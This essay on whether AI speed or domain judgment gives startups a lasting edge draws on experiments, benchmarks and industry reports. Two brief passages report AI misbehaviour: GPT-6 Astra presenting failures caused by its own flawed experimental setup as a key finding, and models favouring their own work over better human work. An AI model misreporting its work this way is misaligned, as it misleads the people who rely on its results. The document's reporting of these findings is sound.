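Revenue gains were largest among the top 10 percent of firms. Suppose that 90 of every 100 control firms earn $1,000 and the other 10 earn $50,000. If the workshops did nothing for the 90 but raised the other 10 to $103,000 each, total revenue would be 1.9 times as high, but a typical founder would have gained nothing. The real pattern was less extreme, since Buteau says the workshops helped startups at every level. But the top tenth of the treated group is only about 25 firms, so a few unusual firms could have changed the average a lot.

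*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the study's preregistered plan, lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of the startup's progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months after the program. The paper reporting the results came out in March 2026, too early to include six-month survival. So we know that treated firms got ahead within ten weeks, but not whether they stayed ahead.

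We also don't know how good their work was, because the experiment counted tasks without measuring quality or errors, as the blogger thinkingaides points out in *The Mapping Problem*. One startup used an AI agent instead of a clinical affairs specialist to write plans for medical trials. If the agent misread the regulator's rules, the startup would have looked productive for ten weeks and discovered the mistake much later.

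### Speed or knowing where to use it

The experiment is stronger evidence for opportunity judgment than for speed. Both groups had the same tools and technical classes, so both could build quickly. The control group even learned the methods that advocates of speed recommend. The treatment gave founders a better idea of where AI could be useful. Kim and colleagues call finding those places the "mapping problem".

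The sizes of the effects also suggest that treated firms chose more valuable tasks rather than just doing the same kind of work faster. They completed 12 percent more tasks but brought in 90 percent more revenue, although a few lucky firms could also produce such a difference. All the extra tasks were internal, such as building products and financial models. Treated firms did no more selling or meeting with investors than the other firms.

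But some of the workshops also taught founders how to iterate faster. Ryz Labs built three versions at once, which is the kind of iteration advocates of speed have in mind, and a founder who copied the method would have gained speed as well as judgment. Separating the effects of speed and judgment would require a third group that learned to build versions side by side but saw no examples of where else to use AI.

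Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26 percent. This is mostly the main result in another form, since treated firms found 2.7 more uses and 1.26 to the power of 2.7 is about 1.9. The estimate is correct only if the workshops raised revenue entirely by increasing the number of uses, but they may also have helped founders choose better ones.

Founders with technical training did not gain more than other founders, and startups that were already ahead gained little or no more than those that weren't. The large gains at the top are consistent with this, because the firms that ended up there had not necessarily started there. The Kenyan experiment had a different result. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that AI advice raised stronger owners' revenue by 15 percent and cut weaker owners' revenue by 8 percent. The Kenyan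 owners had to judge the AI's advice themselves, while the startup founders saw examples that had already worked for someone else.

But if a few one-hour workshops can teach a founder where to use AI, rivals can learn it just as quickly. The treated firms were ahead of firms that hadn't seen the examples, but the examples teach general, codified knowledge that anyone can now read about. An advantage would last longer if it came from knowing, as Ledger's founders do, which steps in a hospital's billing office can safely be automated.

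### Smaller firms, but not more valuable ones

Some firms have used AI from the start and never needed to reorganize. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared such firms with other American startups of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms had 25 percent fewer employees and half a level less hierarchy. Their share of engineers was 13 percent higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower. Yet investors valued the two kinds of firm about equally.

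AI-native firms are worth about a third more per employee than their competitors, but no more in total. Buteau notes that these valuations reflect what investors expect rather than what the firms have earned.

The smaller teams seem to come from building AI into what the firm sells, so that customers get their answers from software instead of staff. Giving employees faster tools doesn't seem to have the same effect, since startups whose job advertisements named tools like ChatGPT or Cursor were not smaller than others. Among companies that sell services, the AI-native ones were about 70 percent smaller. They also employed a larger share of senior people, so a small team can still have plenty of experience.

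### What earlier startups gained from testing

Firms could easily compare versions of a website with A/B testing years before AI made those versions easy to write. If faster iteration has a lasting benefit, the history of A/B testing should show it. Koning and colleagues tracked 35,918 startups weekly from April 2015 to July 2018 and recorded when each one began using a testing tool. Their estimate of the benefit depends heavily on which comparison they used.

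| Comparison | Page views with A/B testing |
|---|---|
| Firms that test and firms that don't | About 16 times as many |
| The same firm before and after it starts testing | About 59% more |
| Also allowing for other web tools it adopted | About 13% more |
| Also allowing for how fast it was already growing | About 9% more |

Nearly all of the first difference arises because successful websites are more likely to run tests. Even the last figure could be too high, because nobody assigned firms to test at random, and a firm might start testing just as it hires a better manager. But *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, the version published in 2022, puts the improvement at 30 to 100 percent after a year of use. The evidence that testing helps is fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

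Testing also made extreme results more common. Firms that tested were more likely to have both weeks with over 100,000 page views and weeks with none. The failures were mostly among young firms. In the 2019 estimates, testing raised a two-year-old startup's chance of getting no visits in a given week by about 5 percentage points. It hardly changed that chance for a seven-year-old startup, but raised its page views by about 17 percent.

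Failing sooner can help. A founder who learns in six months that nobody wants her product can spend the next two years on something better. But the data show only that a startup's website became inactive. Some founders may have abandoned good ideas because an early test went badly.

Koning and colleagues also found that testing helped more when founders had worked at other startups. Each earlier startup added about 10 percent to the page views gained from testing. This fits the argument that speed and judgment depend on each other, but Koning and colleagues call the evidence modest, and the summary of the published version no longer mentions it. They also measured experience with startups rather than with an industry, so a founder of Ledger with fifteen years in a billing office and no earlier startup would have counted as inexperienced.

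Only about 17 percent of the startups ever used a testing tool, and hundreds stopped when the most popular one ended its free plan. Koning and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of testing when most competitors weren't doing it. They ask whether the benefit would last if every firm tested, but they can't tell from their data.

### AI and lean methods in China

A later study, *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (Wang and Wu, 2025), looked at AI and fast testing together in about 1,800 Chinese startups from 2011 to 2020. Wang and Wu estimated how much each firm used AI and lean startup methods from its job advertisements, social media posts and news coverage. They used software copyrights and trademarks to count new products.

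Wang and Wu conclude that AI and lean methods are complements. Combining them is associated with about 20 percent more software products and 25 percent less development time, on top of the separate effects of each. A footnote gives the rest of the calculation. The table shows how the number of software products a firm registers the next year changes when the firm moves one standard deviation above average. The average firm registers nine.

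| What the firm increases by 1 SD | Change in software products |
|---|---|
| AI only | −2.7 |
| Lean methods only | +1.0 |
| Both | −2.7 + 1.0 + 1.8 = +0.1 |

AI and lean methods are complements in the sense that AI does much less harm in firms that use lean methods. But increasing both has almost no benefit, and increasing lean methods alone works better. By these numbers, more AI helps only in firms that are more than about 1.5 standard deviations above average in their use of lean methods.

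That seems too pessimistic, since Wang and Wu also find that AI is associated with more products when they leave out lean methods. The two results are hard to reconcile, and counting job advertisements is a rough way to measure how people work. Nearly all the data also predate generative AI, when using AI usually meant hiring specialists to build a forecasting model. The study supports the idea that AI works better with testing, but not the claim that a firm doing both will gain a lead over its competitors.

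### The slowest step

A tool can make one part of a project much faster without making the whole project much shorter. Suppose Dash takes eight weeks to program a new feature for its billing software, and a hospital then takes two weeks to review the feature's security. If AI makes the programming *s* times as fast, the project takes 2 + 8/*s* weeks.

| Speed of the programming | Length of the project | Speed of the whole project |
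|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 weeks | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 6 weeks | 1.7 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 2.8 weeks | 3.6 times as fast |
| 100 times as fast | 2.08 weeks | 4.8 times as fast |
| Instant | 2 weeks | 5 times as fast |

No programming tool can bring the project below the two weeks the hospital needs. The first tenfold increase in programming speed saves more than seven weeks, and the next saves only about five days. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967.

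After that, Dash can save more time by shortening the review. Suppose Ledger's founders know what hospital security staff worry about and can get approval in one week. With the same tenfold speedup from AI and programmers who are no quicker, Ledger finishes in 1.8 weeks and Dash in 2.8, so expertise has made Ledger the faster firm.

The slow step is often a person checking the AI's work. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an AI system at Google that spent 11 hours, unsupervised, looking for ways to speed up a large program. Reviewers accepted two of its changes and rejected four. One of the accepted changes made long sessions about 40 percent quicker to prepare. If Google ran a hundred such searches a night, its engineers would have hundreds of proposals to read each morning.

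Counting code exaggerates progress, partly because writing code is only part of an engineer's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code had taken half of an engineer's time, writing it eight times as fast would make her less than twice as productive overall.

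### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, may have run into such a limit. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal measure of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, exceeded the trend, but the laboratory credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

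Bottlenecks are a natural explanation. Researchers who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a week still have to wait while it runs, and they share a limited supply of chips. Someone must also decide which experiments to run on them.

The next month, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement here means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next generation of AI systems.

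Both accounts could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may contribute a great deal to each new model but only keep the overall pace from slowing. The laboratory could also be releasing models more often without making more progress each year. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of how fast the laboratory would have advanced without AI's help, and neither account gives one. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial reason to emphasize how much his own product contributes.

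Even if AI only keeps the pace steady, a laboratory that gave it up would probably fall behind its rivals.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The strongest evidence for speed comes from work that almost never has to wait for people. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised Claude while it did the work. The speed is extraordinary, though Anthropic owns Bun and the project was also a good advertisement for Claude.

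GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, used AI to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team. He estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which would make the project roughly three to seven times as fast. The AI cost about $120,000.

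Rewriting existing software suits AI unusually well. The old program already shows what the new one should do, so nobody has to find out what customers want. Engineers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results within seconds. AI therefore speeds up nearly all the work of a rewrite, but a much smaller share of the work of designing a product for hospitals that have never bought one.

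Rivals can do the same, and some have more to gain from it than the pioneers. A new firm used to have an advantage over an established one whose programs were twenty years old and too expensive to replace. If the established firm can now replace them in a few months for $120,000, the new firm loses that advantage. The established firm still needs reliable tests of what its old programs do, and many such programs have few, so firms that kept good tests will be able to move first.

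Dash may also have more newcomers to compete with. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) finds that generative AI has led to more new small firms, with smaller founding teams and less capital. The effects were strongest among first-time founders. The more competitors Dash has, the less likely it is that all of them will be slow.

### When everyone buys speed

Financial trading shows how such a race can develop over many years. When a share's price changes in one market, offers at the old price remain in other markets for an instant. Fast traders try to accept those offers before the people who made them can withdraw them, and whoever's message arrives first wins, however small the lead.

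Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Ordinary trading data omit failed attempts, so they used the exchange's record of every message, which includes them. They found about one race a minute in the shares of each company in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading.

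The prize in each race was tiny, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes total about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of both the wins and the losses. None of the six had a secure lead over the others, although speed kept them all ahead of other firms.

Suppose two trading firms split $100 million a year equally. If one spends $20 million a year on a faster connection, it wins every race and keeps $80 million after paying for the connection. The other then has to spend $20 million as well, and they split the $100 million equally again, but each keeps $30 million instead of $50 million. Neither can stop spending, because the slower firm gets nothing.

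Competition doesn't always shrink the reward for being fastest. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied brief price differences between two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of these differences fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but the profit from catching one stayed about the same. Traders had to be far faster to earn the same amount, so the profits went to those who kept paying for speed.

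Software differs from trading in two ways. A slightly slower software firm can still win plenty of customers, because a hospital doesn't choose its billing system by whose offer arrives a millionth of a second earlier. Races between software firms also get useful products to customers sooner, whereas the London trading races mostly raised investors' costs. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending those races would reduce their measure of trading costs by about 17 percent.

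The comparison with trading will fit better if firms can keep getting faster by paying for more computing. Dash and its rivals can rent the same AI, but a rival with a hundred times the budget could run a hundred times as many agents and test more versions each night than Dash could afford to. Dash's best protection might be that the hospital still takes two weeks to approve either firm's software.

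## Whether AI is taking over expert judgment itself

Ledger's founders have an advantage over Dash only while they judge hospital billing better than any AI system Dash can rent. Chess players lost that kind of advantage years ago, though gradually.

### When people and computers played chess together

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explains that using computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

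For some years afterward, people with computers still beat computers alone. In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov thought they won because they were better at directing their computers.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) studied chess games in which people played alongside engines, programs that pick moves. Being good at ordinary chess did not help people win these games and may even have hurt. Some people were still consistently better than others at playing with an engine, so human skill mattered, but it was a different skill from the one players had spent years acquiring.

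The teams' advantage had disappeared by about the late 2010s, though no single match ended it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, beat one of the strongest engines without losing any of 100 games. A person can improve on an engine's play only by overruling it, and that helps only if the person is usually right when they disagree. A player who overrules the engine ten times in a tournament and is right six times probably helps. If a better engine comes out and he is right only twice, he should stop overruling it, even though he plays as well as ever.

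The comparison with chess may not hold, because chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so an engine can play millions of practice games. Business and research rarely allow that kind of practice. Professional chess players still earn a living because audiences like to watch people play, but that source of income isn't open to Ledger's founders, who check claims.

### Choosing the next experiment

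Research has no fixed rules, but solutions to some research problems can be clearly scored. *TasteVal*, by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, tested people and AI models on eight such problems from AI research, including choosing the data to train a language model. Participants described experiments in words, and a separate AI programmer, the same one for everybody, ran them and reported the results. They could therefore score higher only by choosing better experiments and learning more from them, not by writing better code.

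Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and compared models with the best human attempt at each problem. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with an uncertainty range of about 1.2 to 4.4. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's salary.

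Models have become more efficient much faster than they have improved their final results.

| Compared with the best expert | Time to double | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, before December 2025 | 14 months | 1.8 times |
| Efficiency, since December 2025 | 3 months | 16 times |
| Quality of the final result | 14.6 months | 1.8 times |

Firms gain a lot from this trend if they want a good result soon, but less if they want the best possible result. This supports the case for speed, although both kinds of firm can rent the same model.

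The experts were still better at telling whether a result meant anything. The strongest ones began by measuring how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Models also relied on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores.

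This test gives little sign that people are more original than the models. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' solutions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. No expert solution had one either. About 72 percent of the experts' solutions combined known methods in a new way, 20 percent used a standard recipe, and 8 percent changed a known method.

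On this evidence, AI has part of opportunity judgment, the ability to see what is worth trying next. It can choose experiments well once someone else has picked the problem and a way to score the results. *TasteVal* does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

### Physics problems for under three dollars

Physicists have tested AI on the next stage, doing the calculation once somebody has turned a question into an exact one. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and an expert in a neighboring area would take much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 without hints, at an average cost of about $2.30.

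At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. But when Chandra and colleagues asked the experts who had supplied the problems and graded Astra's answers to look again, the experts found that the errors were in their own solutions and Astra had been right.

Astra still solved 46 problems without internet access. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so the model had apparently memorized much of the literature. That threatens anyone whose advantage is knowing which paper has the right formula. Such knowledge is codified, even if only a few dozen people have it.

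The one problem that Astra never solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, which required reading the question a little loosely. Physicists often have to do this with real data, but one failure isn't enough to show that models can't.

Chandra and colleagues call the collection "turn-the-crank" problems, because solving them means applying known techniques to a slightly new case. Before physicists reach such a calculation, they need a theory, a good question about it, and a way to make the question precise. If the calculation turns out to be too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is almost as interesting. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, AI agents are poor at changing direction like this and, when asked for new problems, focus on details that people find dull. These are impressions rather than measurements, and other physicists may have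 had better results.

Until recently, a supervisor might have given one of these problems to a new graduate student as a first project. The student would have learned the techniques and perhaps published the answer. Now that anyone can buy the answer for $2.30, a student can still do the calculation for practice but can no longer expect to be the first to solve the problem.

### How long a task AI can finish

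To measure AI progress, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks.

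The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

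The tasks that AI can complete inside companies seem to be much shorter than estimates based on METR's measure suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also says the gap is growing.

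The most likely reason is that METR's tasks come with everything a newcomer needs, while a task at OpenAI may depend on a conversation from last month or on code that only two people understand. If so, AI is better at work that any skilled person could do than at work that requires knowing the firm, and people who know the firm keep more of their advantage than one would infer from METR's numbers.

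People who work with AI also speed up when the model improves. In a pilot by two METR researchers, some people used Fable 5 and others used the older Opus 4.6 to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Both groups were people working with a model, so the 1.8-fold speed-up comes from the difference between the models and doesn't measure how much the people contributed.

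### Failing every task while improving quickly

AI did much worse when Epoch AI tested it on the group's own work. In November 2026, six models missed the group's standard on every task. Hong reports that they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a model used to check results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, though, which was analyzing a data center.

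In the earlier round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code worked and the number was correct, but Astra's interpretation of it was wrong, which is a failure of payoff judgment. Only someone who looked at how the experiment was set up would have caught the error.

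Still, AI can be improving quickly even while it fails every task. In October the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on Epoch's tasks. In November Fable 5.2 met 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. If a report must meet ten requirements, and a model's success on each doesn't depend on the others, then raising its success rate on each from 65 to 82 percent raises its chance of meeting all ten from about 1 percent to about 14 percent.

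| Average share of requirements met | Chance that a report meets all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When AI improves from 65 to 82 percent, a person still has to fix nearly every report, so who does the work hardly changes. It changes almost completely when AI improves from 82 to 99 percent. An expert who sees AI fail every month may therefore get little warning before it stops failing.

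Epoch's result is also biased toward showing failure. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try and Epoch now partly automates it. If researchers remove every task that AI masters, the models will seem to fail at everything, however much they improve.

The Remote Labor Index instead measures how often AI agents succeed at real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do. An agent succeeds if people judge its result to be at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent in November 2026, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on about 21 percent.

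This rise is evidence against the idea that AI improves quickly only where a computer can check the answer. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where AI companies can train models on automatically checked answers. But a computer can't easily check whether an animation or a building plan is good enough for a client.

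Some of the gain may have come from AI finishing more of the work. In the first round, more than a third of the failed projects were incomplete or badly formatted, which shows poor implementation rather than poor judgment. The client had also already decided what to ask for, so the index results should worry freelancers who only follow instructions much more than those who tell clients what they need.

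### Testing judgment when experts disagree

Testing whether AI has good judgment is harder where experts can't agree on what good judgment is. Anthropic had this problem with TASTE, a test separate from *TasteVal*. Experienced AI safety researchers picked the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of these choices. Fable 5 agreed with 60 percent at its highest setting and 48 percent at a low one, while random guessing would match about 50 percent.

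In the comments on *TASTE*, a post about the results, a reader pointed out that the researchers barely agreed with one another at first. Their agreement rose above chance only after they discussed the proposals and revised their scores, and the models had no such discussion. A reply confirmed both points. The results may therefore mean that the models lack the researchers' judgment, or that a researcher working alone has little reliable judgment about proposals either.

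Newsroom America reports that METR found a similar weakness in philosophy, where models did worse than people at scoring arguments. Philosophers also disagree with each other. If nobody can tell which of two experts has better judgment, an employer has no sound basis for paying one more, and a model no worse than a typical expert may be good enough. But the employer also can't tell whether the model is that good, so experts in such fields may keep their jobs longer than their accuracy justifies.

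### Mathematics after the autumn of 2026

Mathematics comes closest to being a field where AI can already solve most well-posed problems. Chandra and colleagues list several important open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal expertise in mathematics.

In mathematics, AI companies can match a competitor's result within a day. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and a computer can check both proofs.

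Aaronson also describes a paper posted the same day by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song. It gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables between towns. The method uses no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. People had looked for such a method for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

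Verifying looks the least secure of those three jobs, because proof checkers can do most of it. Simplifying and clarifying help only if people want to understand the result, as Campante argues they will. Nothing about either job suggests that AI can't learn it, and new results may soon come too fast for people to read most of them. In a post two days later, Aaronson mentioned an AI-assisted quantum computing paper by Yupan Liu that would have been one of the top results of 2025. He had almost forgotten it a few days after it appeared.

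The three computer scientists worked on a problem that was already famous, so they didn't need to find it. Mathematicians have spent more than a century collecting precise questions they agree are important. AI could start on that list without having to judge which problems are worth solving, and a person with no training could copy a question from it. Theoretical physics has fewer such questions, which may be why AI agents had not made a notable breakthrough there by October, even though they calculate as well as the best physicists.

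Most businesses are more like physics than mathematics. Ledger has no public list of which hospital problems are worth solving, or what would count as a solution. But the example of mathematics should worry experts whose work arrives as a list, such as tax questions, insurance appeals or requests for a contract. If people remain better than AI at choosing new problems, that skill will matter more in mathematics too as AI works through the famous ones.

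### Whose judgment it is

Some experts would already hand much of their analysis to AI. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said he would now rely on AI over staff economists for much of the council's daily work. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects replies to him. Jared Bernstein, a later chair, said that presidents and their aides want to know how a jobs report fits their own agenda, and that AI is bad at sensing what its audience cares about. Casey Mulligan, who built AI tools at two federal offices, said the offices ended up needing more economists because faster research increased demand for it.

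Anna Wong, an economist at Bloomberg, said a senior person can now go far with just an idea. Her claim depends on the senior person still making the judgments, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests that people may stop doing so without noticing.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst had to make five choices between two reasonable options, such as whether to measure success by crops per hectare or per dollar spent, and whether to recommend expanding the program or ending it. The researchers secretly randomized which option Claude would favor for each analyst and each choice.

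Because the draw was random, any difference between the groups must come from the AI or from luck. Suppose 90 percent of analysts measure crops per hectare when the AI favors it, and 10 percent do when the AI favors the other option. Then the AI has changed the choice of about 80 in every 100 analysts. In the real experiment, the analysts followed the AI's preference on almost every decision.

More than three quarters of participants repeated the AI's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the AI in any explanation. In a later survey, about half said the final recommendation reflected their own ideas more than the AI's. Asking experts whether they still use their own judgment is therefore a poor way to find out.

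It was reasonable for the analysts to follow the AI, since both options were sound and the choice affected no real client. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have accepted a bad suggestion, though many of the BCG consultants did when GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand. But a client who hires an analyst is paying for a choice between reasonable options, and here a random draw mostly determined that choice. Outside an experiment, the AI's recommendations would depend on its training and instructions, so the company that supplies it could end up making the same choice for thousands of clients.

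This also makes second opinions less valuable. If five analysts work independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If all five follow the same AI and it is right 70 percent of the time, asking five is no better than asking one. A hospital that asked both Dash and Ledger whether to appeal a refused claim might not realize that both answers came from the same AI.

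Turner suggests telling the AI to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Ledger's founders could go further by writing down their own answer before they see the AI's. That would make them slower than Dash, but they would learn how often they disagree with the AI and, once the insurers reply, how often they are right when they disagree.
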